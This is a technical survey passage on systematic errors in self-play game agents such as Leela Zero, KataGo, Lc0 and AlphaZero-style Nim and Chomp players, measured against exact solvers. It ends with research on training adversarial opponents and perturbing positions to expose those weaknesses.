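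None of them had data, but two later observations fit the idea that self-play skews the games a network learns from. xela noticed that strong Leela Zero networks gave a low probability to running out of a working ladder, but once the first running move was on the board, they often made the next one their top choice. xela's explanation was that once a program stops starting bad escapes, its games contain only good ones. In those games, a player who has begun to run is usually right to continue, so the network learns to keep running instead of checking the far corner.

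Tian wrote in his talk slides, *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, that the team had not solved ladders in ELF OpenGo. He explained that the value of a ladder propagates slowly in training because only one long path is correct, and that the program was strong because it chose other moves that avoid these situations. Avoiding ladders does little harm against a copy of itself, and it also keeps them out of the training data. Uberdude recalled that Leela Zero, around network 157, tended to evaluate ladders as if they worked, while ELF tended to evaluate them as if they failed. This is one player's impression, but if it is accurate, two programs with nearly the same training recipe developed opposite biases, and self-play corrected neither for a long time.

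### ELF OpenGo's mistakes over training

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) measured the problem directly in *ELF OpenGo*. They collected 100 games containing ladders that an early version of their program had played on CGOS, a server where Go programs compete. From each game they took the position that decided the ladder, and they rotated and reflected it to get eight versions. They then recorded how often networks from different points in the main training run chose a losing move. They tested the networks at 1,600 visits per move, the same as in ELF's own training games, and at 6,400.

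The rate of ladder mistakes fluctuated widely instead of falling steadily. Ladder play tended to improve while the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, stayed fixed. Each time the team reduced the learning rate, after 500,000 and 1,000,000 training steps, ladder play got worse before it recovered. The networks still made mistakes late in a run of 1.5 million steps and about 20 million games. The larger search reduced the mistakes but didn't eliminate them. The team measured a gain of about 200 Elo from doubling the visits, so the larger search makes the program roughly 400 Elo stronger.

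The persistence of ELF's errors on the ladder set is more informative than their exact rate, which doesn't measure how often ELF misreads an ordinary ladder. All the positions came from games played by an earlier version of the same program in which a ladder had become important, so they are probably harder than average. The eight versions of each position are also not independent, so the effective sample is closer to 100 than 800.

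The same weakness appeared in ELF's games against humans. In its 20 wins against professionals, ELF's estimate of its chances sometimes dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained the advantage but lost it over the following moves. ELF also won 27 of 27 games against Taiwanese professionals at only 2,000 visits per move. A player can evidently misjudge a whole class of positions and still win every game, provided its opponents don't aim for those positions or can't keep the advantage they gain from them.

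Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks, the neighbour-by-neighbour design described above, are badly suited to ladders and memorise particular cases. The Facebook post offers a more specific guess, that networks need separate training for each additional step in a ladder. Neither claim is backed by a test comparing ladders of different lengths. Later Leela Zero networks give some reason to doubt the stronger claim, because at least one of them reacts to breakers without having to read the ladder.

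### Seven Leela Zero networks on the same ladder

xela's test was informal but unusually well documented. It used seven networks from different stages of Leela Zero's training and gave each 2,000 visits on four problems. Two came from the board where the ladder works and two from the board where Q16 breaks it. On each board, one problem asked whether White should start the ladder and the other whether Black should run.

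The oldest of the seven, network 45, failed both problems with the working ladder. It had trained on about 1.5 million games and could challenge strong amateurs, yet many of the lines it searched put White's atari on the wrong side. The other six networks solved both problems. With the broken ladder, the networks ranked differently. The table shows the results when White had to decide whether to start the chase at G4.

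| Network | Blocks | Policy probability of G4, ladder works | Policy probability of G4, ladder broken | Visits to G4, ladder broken | Choice, ladder broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | C3 (acceptable) |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | C3 (acceptable) |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | C6 (acceptable) |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | G4 (mistake) |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | G4 (mistake) |
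| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | G4 (mistake) |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | H3 (probably best) |

In the first six rows the two probabilities are almost equal. The policy heads of these networks proposed the ladder about as strongly when it was a blunder as when it was the best move on the board. Only network 258 made a sharp distinction, and it needed hardly any search to do so. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, because stones in the other two corners also change colour between the boards.)

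The weakest three networks nevertheless avoided the mistake, while the next three, though much stronger, made it. xela traced the search of network 116 to see why. After White's G4, its policy head gave Black's escape at F5 a probability of only 6%, against 40% and 31% for moves in two other corners. The search spent 34 visits on the escape and followed the ladder partway. There the value head rated White's chances at 79%, and the search turned to other moves. Network 57's early evaluations were less confident, and it kept reading, switching to another move after just over 500 total visits. The middle networks' knowledge of ladders led them to stop reading early, even when that was unsafe.

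More search helps little when the policy head gives the right move a low probability. xela ran network 45 for a million visits on the working ladder. Of these, 967,909 went to the inferior move C3 and 13,831 to G4. The final estimates of White's winning chances were 37.5% for C3 and 35.4% for G4, a narrower gap than before, but C3 still ranked first.

A value head that evaluates a ladder correctly almost to the end can still misjudge the last step. In one line of the working ladder, network 91 reached a position where White could capture the entire chain of more than twenty stones on the next move, yet it gave Black a 69% chance of winning. Four visits later, it gave Black 17%, and once the capturing stone was on the board, it gave White 100%.

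Network 258 passed all four problems, but they used only two boards. Uberdude pointed out that it might have learned something crude, such as "a black stone in the top right is good for Black in this ladder". He proposed moving the ladder breaker one point at a time until it stops working, to see whether the network detects the change. Another contributor, ez4u, then found a failure in a later network, 266, close to the same position. After White started the working ladder, ez4u had Black play P15, in the ladder's path. White's favoured reply nearby did not restore the ladder, so Black could escape through F5. Leela Zero tried that escape only three times in 1.3 million visits. When ez4u played it on the board, the program detected the problem within 2,000 visits. A 15-block KataGo network handled the same situation with 252 visits in total.

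The failure of network 266 matters more than the success of 258 because it separates two abilities. Network 266 could evaluate the escape when given the position, but it could not guide its search to it.

### One channel for the ladder breaker

Researchers examined the internals of Leela Zero's strongest 40-block network to find out how it detects a ladder breaker. They made 50 pairs of boards, varying the locations of the ladder and the breaker across pairs. The two boards in each pair differed only in whether the breaker was present. When they ran the network without search, the geometric mean of its probability for the move that continues the ladder was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. The network therefore reacts to breakers in more than one familiar position, which partly answers Uberdude's doubt.

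To find where the difference comes from, they used activation patching. An activation is one of the numbers that a network computes on its way from input to output. In this network every block produces 256 grids of activations, called channels, each the size of the board. The experimenter runs the network on the board without a breaker, but overwrites some chosen activations with those from the board that has one. If $\ell_0$ is the log probability of the ladder move without a breaker, $\ell_1$ the log probability with one, and $\ell_p$ the log probability after the overwriting, then the share of the effect that passes through the chosen activations is

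$$\frac{\ell_p - \ell_0}{\ell_1 - \ell_0}$$

A share of 0 means the overwritten numbers made no difference, and a share of 1 means they account for all of it.

Overwriting channel 118 in the first five blocks gave a share of 79.9%. This lowered the ladder move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%, although it overwrote only 1,805 of the network's activations and the board contained no breaker. The next most important channel gave 15.7%. Path patching, a variant that changes the signal only along selected routes through the network, showed that the early blocks affect the output almost entirely through later blocks. The breaker signal also appears about as early as it could. On one of the test boards, information about the breaker needed at least four blocks to reach the ladder, and by that depth channel 118 already differed sharply between the two boards.

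This is hard to reconcile with the network having memorised whole ladders one by one. Channel 118 seems instead to detect a stone on the relevant diagonal, which is narrower than a human's understanding of ladders. When the researchers moved a stone so that there was no ladder at all, channel 118 hardly changed, although the policy head's output changed completely. Some other part of the network detects that a ladder is under way, but the researchers didn't identify it. They also didn't explain how channel 118 gets its signal. 154 channels in the preceding blocks accounted for only about 40% of its effect.

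The network also has to learn each of the four diagonal directions separately, because its design doesn't treat a rotated board as equivalent to the original. The researchers studied one direction in detail, and the other three appear to have similar early channels. They limited the study to two starting lengths because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ladders. A likely reason is that strong players almost never play a ladder out, so the training games contain few long ones to learn from.

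### Miscounting the liberties of large groups

Leela Zero had a related problem with liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones. Issue 877 in the project's GitHub tracker collects positions in which the program fails to recognize that a large group is in atari, with only one liberty left, or that a certain move will put it there. A few lines of ordinary code can solve this task exactly by going through the connected stones and listing their liberties.

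A convolutional network has no such loop. The liberties of a small group all lie within a few points of each other, so a few layers can cover them. For a group that winds across the board, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone without counting an empty point twice when two of the group's stones touch it. Networks generally handle small groups well and fail on large, spread-out ones, which suggests they have learned many overlapping rules of thumb instead of a general procedure. The combinations these rules get wrong are rare in self-play.

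Training doesn't reward an exact count of liberties in most positions. Suppose a group has two liberties, but the opponent can't safely fill one of them without first making a connecting move. Capturing the group then takes three moves, which is the count that matters in a fight. A network that predicts results well will learn something close to this tactical count, which depends on the surroundings and has no simple definition. The literal count becomes decisive when a large group runs short of liberties and neither side has prepared for it.

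A user's report from February 2019, *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, describes a related failure in a handicap game against another program, PhoenixGo. Leela Zero's network 203 estimated its winning chances at up to 90% and missed the danger of filling one of its own liberties, even at 10,000 visits. The report covers a single position, which involves a shortage of liberties rather than a very large group, but it shows that a search of ordinary size can miss a tactical threat a few moves away. Leela Zero was also vulnerable to the attack on ring-shaped groups that later beat KataGo.

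### Giving the network the answer

Two of the original AlphaGo's inputs indicated whether a move would capture stones in a ladder or escape from one. DeepMind removed them from AlphaGo Zero to show that a program could play at the top level without hand-made features, and reported that this program learned ladders late in training. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also left them out because their developers wanted to reproduce DeepMind's result. These programs' trouble with ladders was therefore partly a result of learning from the rules alone.

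KataGo restores this knowledge through the liberty and ladder inputs that Wu added. Conventional code computes both before the network evaluates the board. A ladder solver is easy to write because the runner nearly always has one move and the chaser at most two. The code tries each atari in turn, follows the forced replies, and backtracks when the runner gets three liberties. It can follow a 42-move line in a tiny fraction of a second, and the distance to the breaker doesn't matter.

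In tests during KataGo's development, adding liberty counts as an input appeared to stop the network from overlooking shortages of liberties, but it did little for ladders, where the groups are small and the difficulty is accounting for a distant stone. The ladder input stopped the program from misreading common ladders, but made it worse at the occasional position where a player should chase a broken ladder on purpose, because the forcing moves place stones that kill another group on the far side of the board. Lee Sedol once played a famous game of this kind. When the input shows that a ladder fails, the network gives the chase a low probability, and the search explores it less. Ordinary ladders are perhaps a hundred times as common as these exceptions, so the trade was a good one.

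The ladder input did not prevent every ladder mistake. In *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, sunshower (2021) posted a position in which a recent 40-block KataGo network chose a losing move even after more than 500,000 visits. The move relied on a ladder that would arise a few moves later and would not work. An older KataGo network avoided the mistake, so further training had apparently weakened the newer network's play in this position. The person who replied was almost certainly Wu, since he offered to see whether the position could be used in KataGo's training. He called the mistake a misreading of a deep tactic around the ladder breaker and "not exactly a blind spot". That seems fair, because the solver gives the right answer for the board it receives, but the search still has to reach the board on which the ladder begins.

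Changing the network's design is another option, and it doesn't require a solver. In 2025 Ju and colleagues built ResTNet, which alternates the usual residual blocks with transformer blocks, which let any point on the board exchange information directly with any other. Accuracy at recognising ladders rose from 59.15% to 80.01%, though a short program can solve the same task exactly. Their 19×19 networks learned from human games, so the result is evidence of how well the design can represent ladders, but it doesn't show what the same network would learn from self-play.

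Hand-made inputs work only when developers know about the flaw and can compute the correct answer. Ladders met both conditions, since every beginner learns them and developers knew how to solve them. No short program can decide in general whether a group will live, so a developer who suspects that a network misjudges life and death has no exact answer to feed it. The June 2022 KataGo network had inputs from a ladder solver and liberty counts, but it still treated doomed ring-shaped groups as safe.

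## Errors counted against perfect play

KataGo's ladder solver gives exact answers for one tactic. In chess endings with few pieces, certain Go endgames, and small games such as Nim and Connect Four, a program can compute the correct move for the whole position. Researchers can then count an agent's errors over thousands or millions of positions instead of inferring them from lost games. They can also separate errors that give up a win from errors that don't change the result.

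### Chess endings with three and four pieces

An endgame tablebase lists every legal chess position with a given set of pieces, together with its result under perfect play. The program that builds it works backwards, first marking every checkmate as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Tablebases now cover endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

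Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to test two networks from the same training run of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), the chess counterpart of Leela Zero. The weak network dated from shortly after the start of training, and the strong one had a self-play rating about 1,350 Elo higher. The test covered nine types of ending with three or four pieces and included every position where the choice of move can change the result, treating mirror images as one. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that won more slowly than necessary counted as correct.

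In three-piece endings, the strong network made 5 mistakes in about 54,000 positions without search and none with 400 visits. The table shows the number of mistakes in four-piece endings where each side has a king and one other piece.

| Ending | Positions | Weak network, no search | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 3,075 | 36 |
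| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 13,227 | 196 |

Training and search both greatly reduced errors in these six endings. The weak network spoiled the result in 10% of positions and the strong one in 0.23%. With a search of 400 visits, the strong network went wrong in 714 of 20.6 million positions, about 1 in 29,000.

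The remaining errors are unevenly spread. In queen against rook, draws make up only 3.4% of the positions. Without search, the strong network got 2% of these draws wrong but only 0.15% of the wins. Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by how many moves away the deciding checkmate was, and the raw network made more errors in the groups that contained fewer positions. This supports the coverage argument only loosely, because a group that is small in the tablebase may still be common in self-play. They left a count of the training data for later work. With 400 visits of search, the only remaining mistakes were in positions where the checkmate was many moves away.

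### Go endgames decided by half a point

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, made a similar comparison for Go. They also note that some five-piece chess endings are far beyond even the strongest Lc0 network with deep search, so the near-perfect record above may not extend to endings with more pieces.

An exact solver for Go needs an endgame in which safe stones already divide the board into separate unfinished areas. The solver analyses each area separately and calculates how much a move there would gain, called the move's incentive. A move is optimal if its incentive is at least as good as all the others. If the best candidates can't be ranked this way, the solver compares them by ordinary look-ahead. It can handle endgames that last more than 60 moves because it never has to search all the areas together.

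The hardest test positions were 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play. Usually only one or two moves preserve the win. A strong 18-block KataGo network, newer than the June 2022 one, found a winning move in 58.2% of these problems without search and in 73.6% with 100 visits, averaged over five runs. On modified versions that separate the areas more clearly, it scored 61.8% and 77.3%. On two larger and easier sets, where many positions have four to ten winning moves, it scored 98.3% and 99.7% with 100 visits.

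Berlekamp and Wolfe composed their problems to be difficult, so KataGo's failure on a quarter of them overstates how often it errs in ordinary endgames. Still, the positions contain no exotic shapes. Husna and Müller found that KataGo's mistakes tend to involve long corridors, narrow strips of empty points that one player is entering and the other is trying to close. Moves in different corridors differ in value by small amounts that the network hasn't learned, and it often chooses a simple capture that is worth slightly less. In matches against the solver, KataGo with 500 visits per move kept the win in 90.8% of the won positions it started from in one of the easier sets.

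The solver also identifies errors that do not change who wins. In 345 positions from the other easier set, one move has the best incentive. Without search, the strong network chose a winning move in all 345, but the best one only 72.8% of the time. Its other choices were slightly inferior but still won. The win–loss result used to train the value head does not distinguish between these moves. The same imprecision can lose the game when only one move wins, as in many of the Berlekamp and Wolfe problems. Harmless errors, which lost games would not reveal, may therefore indicate where an agent will make losing ones.

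### Searches that replace a right move with a wrong one

Search corrected most of Lc0's mistakes, but it also introduced some. In one queen ending, White's king can give check by stepping out of the way of its own queen. Moving to b5 wins, while moving to d6 only draws. The policy head gave the winning move a slightly higher probability, 7.28% against 7.02%, but the value head wrongly rated the drawing move higher, 0.283 against 0.271. In a small search, a move's average value comes mostly from positions just after it, so the value head's error led the search to choose the drawing move. A deeper search reached positions that the value head evaluated more accurately, and the winning move then ranked first.

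An error in a pawn ending took longer to correct. The policy head favoured the winning pawn move, but with searches of up to 1,600 visits Lc0 chose a king move that only draws. At around 2,200 visits the tree became deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 onwards Lc0 played the pawn move. In a third ending, the policy head and the search were both wrong at first, and Lc0 needed about 12,000 visits to find a winning move. Haque and colleagues conclude that deep search eventually overcame the problem in the endings they analysed.

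More search did not reliably correct KataGo's errors in Go endgames. When Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. Each of the hard sets has only 22 problems, so one changed answer moves the rate by 4.5 percentage points, and the decline could be partly chance. However, individual positions show the same pattern. In a modified version of problem C.11, KataGo began choosing a winning move at about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one in a longer search. It rated both moves highly throughout. In problem C.3, it never found the only winning move, and after 25,600 visits nearly all further search went to a losing one.

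The difference probably comes from how accurately the network evaluates deeper positions. In the chess endings, extra visits reach positions that the value head evaluates correctly, or the end of the game. In the Go endgames, the half point may still depend on dozens of moves in several areas, and the value head can be just as wrong 10 moves later. In that case, extra visits add more bad estimates to the average.

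### Rare shapes in life-and-death problems

In a life-and-death problem in Go, the player must work out whether a group of stones can survive. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu et al., 2025) examines a program that can prove the answer. Each line of the proof ends when the opponent has captured the group or the group has become pass-alive. The program identifies the part of the board that matters to the proof, so it can skip moves elsewhere. A small network guides the search. It was trained on 2.5 million self-play games that started from 2,946 textbook problems.

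The solver proved 83 of 106 problems from Cho Chikun's *Life and Death Dictionary* within five minutes each. Shih and colleagues analysed seven of these in detail. The network's most striking misjudgements involved ishinoshita ("under the stones"), in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then plays in the emptied space to capture the stones that took them. In one such problem, Black lives with correct play, yet the value head gave White 0.99 on a scale from −1 to +1. In another, where White lives by a similar sacrifice, it gave Black 0.99, and search eventually brought the estimate down to −0.95. The policy head had ranked White's surprising first move second, at 11% probability, so the search had a reason to examine it despite the value head's estimate.

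Shih and colleagues suggest that these patterns were too rare in the training data and propose adding more examples, but they did not test this. They chose the seven problems from the solved ones, partly for their unusual patterns, so the study shows how such a network can fail but not how often. It is also weak evidence about KataGo, whose networks are much larger.

One of the apparent errors depends on how a correct answer is defined. The book counts the solver's move as wrong because the group lives with less territory than it could have had. The solver only has to save the group, so the move is correct for that purpose. In a real game, the lost points could decide the result.

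### Why Nim is hard to learn

More examples should fix an error caused only by rarity. In Nim, the obstacle seems to be the winning rule itself. The game starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available in any position.

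A short calculation gives perfect play. One writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise that player can win by making every column even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the columns look like this:

```
 1 = 0 0 0 1
 3 = 0 0 1 1
 5 = 0 1 0 1
 7 = 0 1 1 1
 9 = 1 0 0 1
     -------
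     1 2 2 5   ones per column
```

The first and last columns are odd. Removing the whole heap of nine makes all four even, and this is the winning move.

Zhou and Riis (2022) argue in *Impartial Games* that parity, whether a number is odd or even, makes Nim hard for self-play agents. Part of a Go or chess board usually gives some idea of who is ahead, but in Nim, seeing all but one of the heaps gives almost no information about who is winning. Neural networks normally improve gradually by learning features that partly predict the answer, and parity offers hardly any. Misleading game results also make learning harder, especially early in training. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network guessing at parity. The network and the search then can't improve each other.

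To test this, they trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, using 50, 60 and 100 visits per move respectively. The network was an LSTM, which reads its input in sequence and can in principle compute parity. The value head's accuracy, measured by whether it gave the right sign, reached 90% with five heaps and a little over 60% with six, but stayed near 50% with seven. The policy head with seven heaps was hardly better than random choice.

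The value head's 90% accuracy on positions with five heaps is no better than always predicting a win, since only 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move. The evidence from single positions is stronger. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, but the trained policy head gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. In a search of 4.2 million visits, the winning move received about nine, even though the value head correctly rated taking eight as losing. In a six-heap position where the policy head also favoured a losing move, but less strongly, the winning move had most of the visits after 65,536 and 99.1% of them after 4.2 million.

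Zhou and Riis found a related case in chess, in which Lc0 missed a forced checkmate in five moves during a game against the engine Stockfish. Its policy head gave the right first move a probability of 16.5% and another move 35.9%, and Lc0 did not find the mate after more than a million search visits. A conventional chess search would typically find it almost at once.

Two control experiments address the question of rare visits. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables that store a separate policy and value for every position. Tables can represent any rule exactly, but they learn nothing about positions they have not visited. With five heaps and otherwise identical training, the tables' accuracy rose with the number of positions visited, to about 80%. Their policy accuracy was roughly twice the network's, so the self-play games contained information that the network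 failed to use. But the tables predicted the winner no better than the network did, which complicates the claim that parity is the whole problem.

The second control changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. This result rules out a basic fault in the program or in how it encodes the board. The result is weaker evidence about parity, because the altered game is easier in almost every way.

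### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis use these results to distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the game's standard starting position. An expert finds an optimal move in every position that legal play can reach. A champion can have large gaps in its knowledge if it can always steer the game away from them.

A Nim board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one illustrates the difference between a champion and an expert. The first player wins by removing the heap of two, because the players must then take the single counters one at a time and the first player takes the last one. An agent that has memorised this opening move is therefore a champion on this board. To be an expert, it would also need to know what to do with a heap of two and any number of single counters, which requires working out whether that number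 is odd or even.

KataGo is not a champion by this definition, because Wang and colleagues beat it in games from the empty board. Zhou and Riis's measurements don't meet the definition either, because they track champion-level strength through Elo ratings against earlier versions of the same agent. Those ratings rose while the seven-heap policy stayed close to random. An agent can beat its predecessors, and so raise its self-play rating, without learning the rule that decides the game.

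### Connect Four and Chomp with exact labels

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues distinguished what a network can learn from what it learns through self-play. They used Connect Four and Chomp, an impartial game played on a grid of squares. In Chomp, each move removes a square and all remaining squares below it and to its right. The player who takes the top-left square loses.

The reference for Chomp, or oracle, calculates a number for every position, called its Grundy number. This is the smallest whole number, counting from zero, that does not belong to any position one move away. A position is lost for the player to move exactly when its number is zero, so correct play from a won position means moving to a position numbered zero. Every miss in the Chomp figures therefore gives up a win. The Connect Four oracle is stricter, since it counts only the fastest win or the slowest loss as correct.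 Some of the misses counted there did not change the result, so ordinary AlphaZero kept the result more often than its 78.5% match rate suggests.

On square Chomp boards of 9×9 and 10×10, ordinary AlphaZero made no mistakes in the games that Kong and colleagues traced. On square boards, the first player can win simply by taking the square diagonally next to the corner, which leaves an L with two equal arms, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Rectangular boards lack this symmetry, and AlphaZero matched the oracle on 60.9% of moves from won positions on a 9×10 board and 47.4% on a 10×11 board. Its first move was a mistake in all 60 test games on each of these two boards.

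Kong and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewards the policy head for assigning probability to the oracle's moves. They kept the network, the search and the number of games the same. The table shows the share of moves that matched the oracle. For the small random sample, it also gives the number of positions in brackets.

| Game | Ordinary AlphaZero, own games | With exact labels, own games | With exact labels, random positions |
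|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 100% (34) |
| Chomp 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% | 82.9% (35) |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 76.8% (56) |

The improvement in Chomp shows that the network could represent far better play than it had learned from self-play, so the main obstacle in rectangular Chomp was the training signal, not the size or design of the network. In Connect Four the exact labels helped less, and every one of the 60 test games contained at least one miss. The 10×11 result also matches the distinction between champions and experts, since the agent played perfectly in all 60 games from the starting position but chose a losing move in 6 of 35 random positions.

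The study also counted the misleading results described earlier, in which the player to move won from a lost position. In ordinary AlphaZero's Connect Four test games, this happened in 117 of 814 lost positions, or 14.4%. Exact labels did not reliably reduce this rate. With the extra term, it was 17.4% in Connect Four, and in 9×10 Chomp it rose from 3.1% to 14%. The extra term improves the choice of moves, but the value head still learns from the results of games.

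For Nim, Riis had proposed giving the network several successive positions as input, but this remedy did not help in Chomp. Kong and colleagues did not compare their method with Go-Exploit, which starts self-play games from later positions, so they cannot tell how much they would have gained from better coverage of positions alone. Their training runs were also small by the standards of Go, at 7,000 games each for Chomp and 14,000 for Connect Four. Longer training might have corrected some of the errors without an oracle.

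### A simple rule that KataGo fails to follow

Wang and colleagues built a Go position by hand in which a person can see the winning strategy at once. Black's stones are in separate columns, with two empty points between neighbouring groups, and a large white group is on the right. Black moves first. If White plays on one of the two points between a pair of black groups, Black must immediately take the other to connect them. If White plays anywhere else, Black connects any two groups that are still apart. Whatever White plays, all of Black's groups eventually join up, surround the white group and capture it.

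Black can force a win from this position, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. Each loss therefore includes an error that turned a won game into a lost one.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that the length of the task causes the failure. Black has to answer every threat, and one omission lets White occupy both points of a gap and permanently separate the groups. They compare the task to a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which an agent walks along the edge of a cliff. Even a small error rate per move is enough to cause frequent losses. If Black needed 20 correct replies in a row and had a 2.5% chance of missing each one, it would lose about 40% of the games.

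This does not explain why KataGo would miss an obvious local reply even 2.5% of the time. The rule seems easy to represent, unlike the parity rule in Nim, because each reply depends only on the two points of one gap. But the whole position looks nothing like a normal game, so the value head may misestimate how much is at stake when White threatens to cut. Testing KataGo on boards with fewer gaps would help separate the two explanations. If length is the cause, the loss rate should fall steadily as gaps are removed, whereas a misestimate could persist even with few gaps.

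Solving a position exactly can prove that an agent misplays it, but not that an opponent could force the agent into it from the empty board, since a strong player might never let the position arise.

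## Training an opponent to find a weakness

If an opponent keeps beating an agent from the empty board, it must be leading the agent into positions that the agent misplays. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for KataGo's weaknesses by training a program only to beat it. They call this program the adversary and the agent it attacks the victim. The victim never changes during training, so the adversary has a much narrower task than learning to play Go well.

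### A fixed opponent as part of the environment

The approach comes from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, who tried it on simulated robots. In a two-player game, the next position depends on the current position $s$ and on what both players do. If the victim follows a fixed strategy $\pi_v$, its behaviour can become part of the rules that the adversary faces:

$$T_\alpha(s, a) = T(s, a, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

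Here $T$ gives the next position in the original game, $a$ is the adversary's action, and $a_v$ is the action drawn from the victim's strategy. $T_\alpha$ describes a single-player problem in which the victim's mistakes are regular features of the environment, so the adversary can learn to exploit them by trial and error.

The victims were networks that controlled humanoid bodies in simple contests. Other researchers had trained them by self-play against random older versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many. In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. The ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversary won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the sight of it somehow disrupted the runner's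 movements.

Gleave and colleagues checked this explanation by replacing the runner's information about its opponent's position with a constant value. The runner then beat the adversary 99% of the time. Against the ordinary blocker, the same change increased the runner's loss rate from 47% to 78%. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to cause the failure. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of these contests, although they won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts.

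The method worked less well in sumo wrestling, where an adversary that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the kneeling figure, but the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against two other victims. The networks were far from superhuman, and a small disturbance can ruin a two-legged robot's movements. A Go program chooses among separate moves and can look ahead, so the robot results did not show whether a similar attack would work on one.

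### Adding stones to a position

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, also tested Go programs by taking positions from recorded games and adding one or two stones that should make no difference. They used KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner. A stone counted as meaningless if placing it changed the examiner's estimate of the winning chances by at most 0.1 compared with passing. An attack on a program's choice of move succeeded if the program chose a good move on the original board but, on the edited board, chose one that the examiner rated at least 0.5 worse.

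In one example, KataGo with 50 visits correctly killed a group of white stones on the original board. When two pointless stones were added far away, it saved four of its own stones instead and let the white group live. Lan and colleagues searched 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games for such positions. With two added stones, they found at least one in every game when KataGo used up to 25 visits, and in 68% of the games when it used 50. With one added stone, the success rate fell from 79% at 25 visits to 21% at 50.

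Many of these failures occurred because the network takes recent moves as an input. The added stones are recorded as the latest moves, which draws the network's attention away from the real fight. When Lan and colleagues averaged the policy head's outputs for the original move record and a reordered one, the attack's success rate against KataGo without search fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone and from 100% to 89% with two.

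Wang and colleagues object that no opponent could carry out this attack in a game, because the move record implies that KataGo itself has just chosen a pointless move. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could simply make it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a program into the positions they found. They report success rates for KataGo with search only up to 50 visits, plus one example at 100. By the earlier estimate, the June 2022 network needs roughly 128 visits to surpass the best humans. Their results therefore show that KataGo's judgement is fragile at low visits, but not that an opponent can exploit this.

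### What a winning adversary proves

A winning adversary gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Let $u(\alpha,\mu)$ be the average result of an adversary $\alpha$ against a victim $\mu$, with +1 for each win and −1 for each loss. If each side plays Black in half the games, perfect play by both gives an average of 0. The victim's exploitability is then the best average that any opponent could achieve:

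$$\max_{\alpha'} u(\alpha', \mu) \;\ge\; u(\alpha, \mu)$$

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1, an adversary that wins 97% of its games averages 0.94, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. A failed attack doesn't give a useful upper bound on exploitability, because a different adversary might succeed.

Computing the best response to a strategy is infeasible in large poker games, so earlier poker researchers paired a shallow search with a simple poker-specific estimate of each position and measured how much the resulting opponent won. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) replaced the poker-specific parts with deep reinforcement learning and a deeper search. The agents it was tested against included a replica of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, this trained opponent won 90% of its Go games against the replica without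 search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits.

It is unclear whether that replica was superhuman, because nobody had tested it against people or against KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated how strong it was with 800 visits by comparing it with several other players. Their estimates ranged from roughly the world's top 300 to slightly better than the best human. KataGo was clearly superhuman when given enough visits.

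High exploitability alone does not imply a blind spot, since a program that played better Go would also beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore track the compute used to train and run the adversary as well as its win rate. Otherwise, training another KataGo for longer or giving it a deeper search would count as a successful attack. They also check that the adversary loses to players whom KataGo beats. If an adversary uses little compute and is weak against other opponents, its wins are very unlikely to come from general strength.

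### Victim-play

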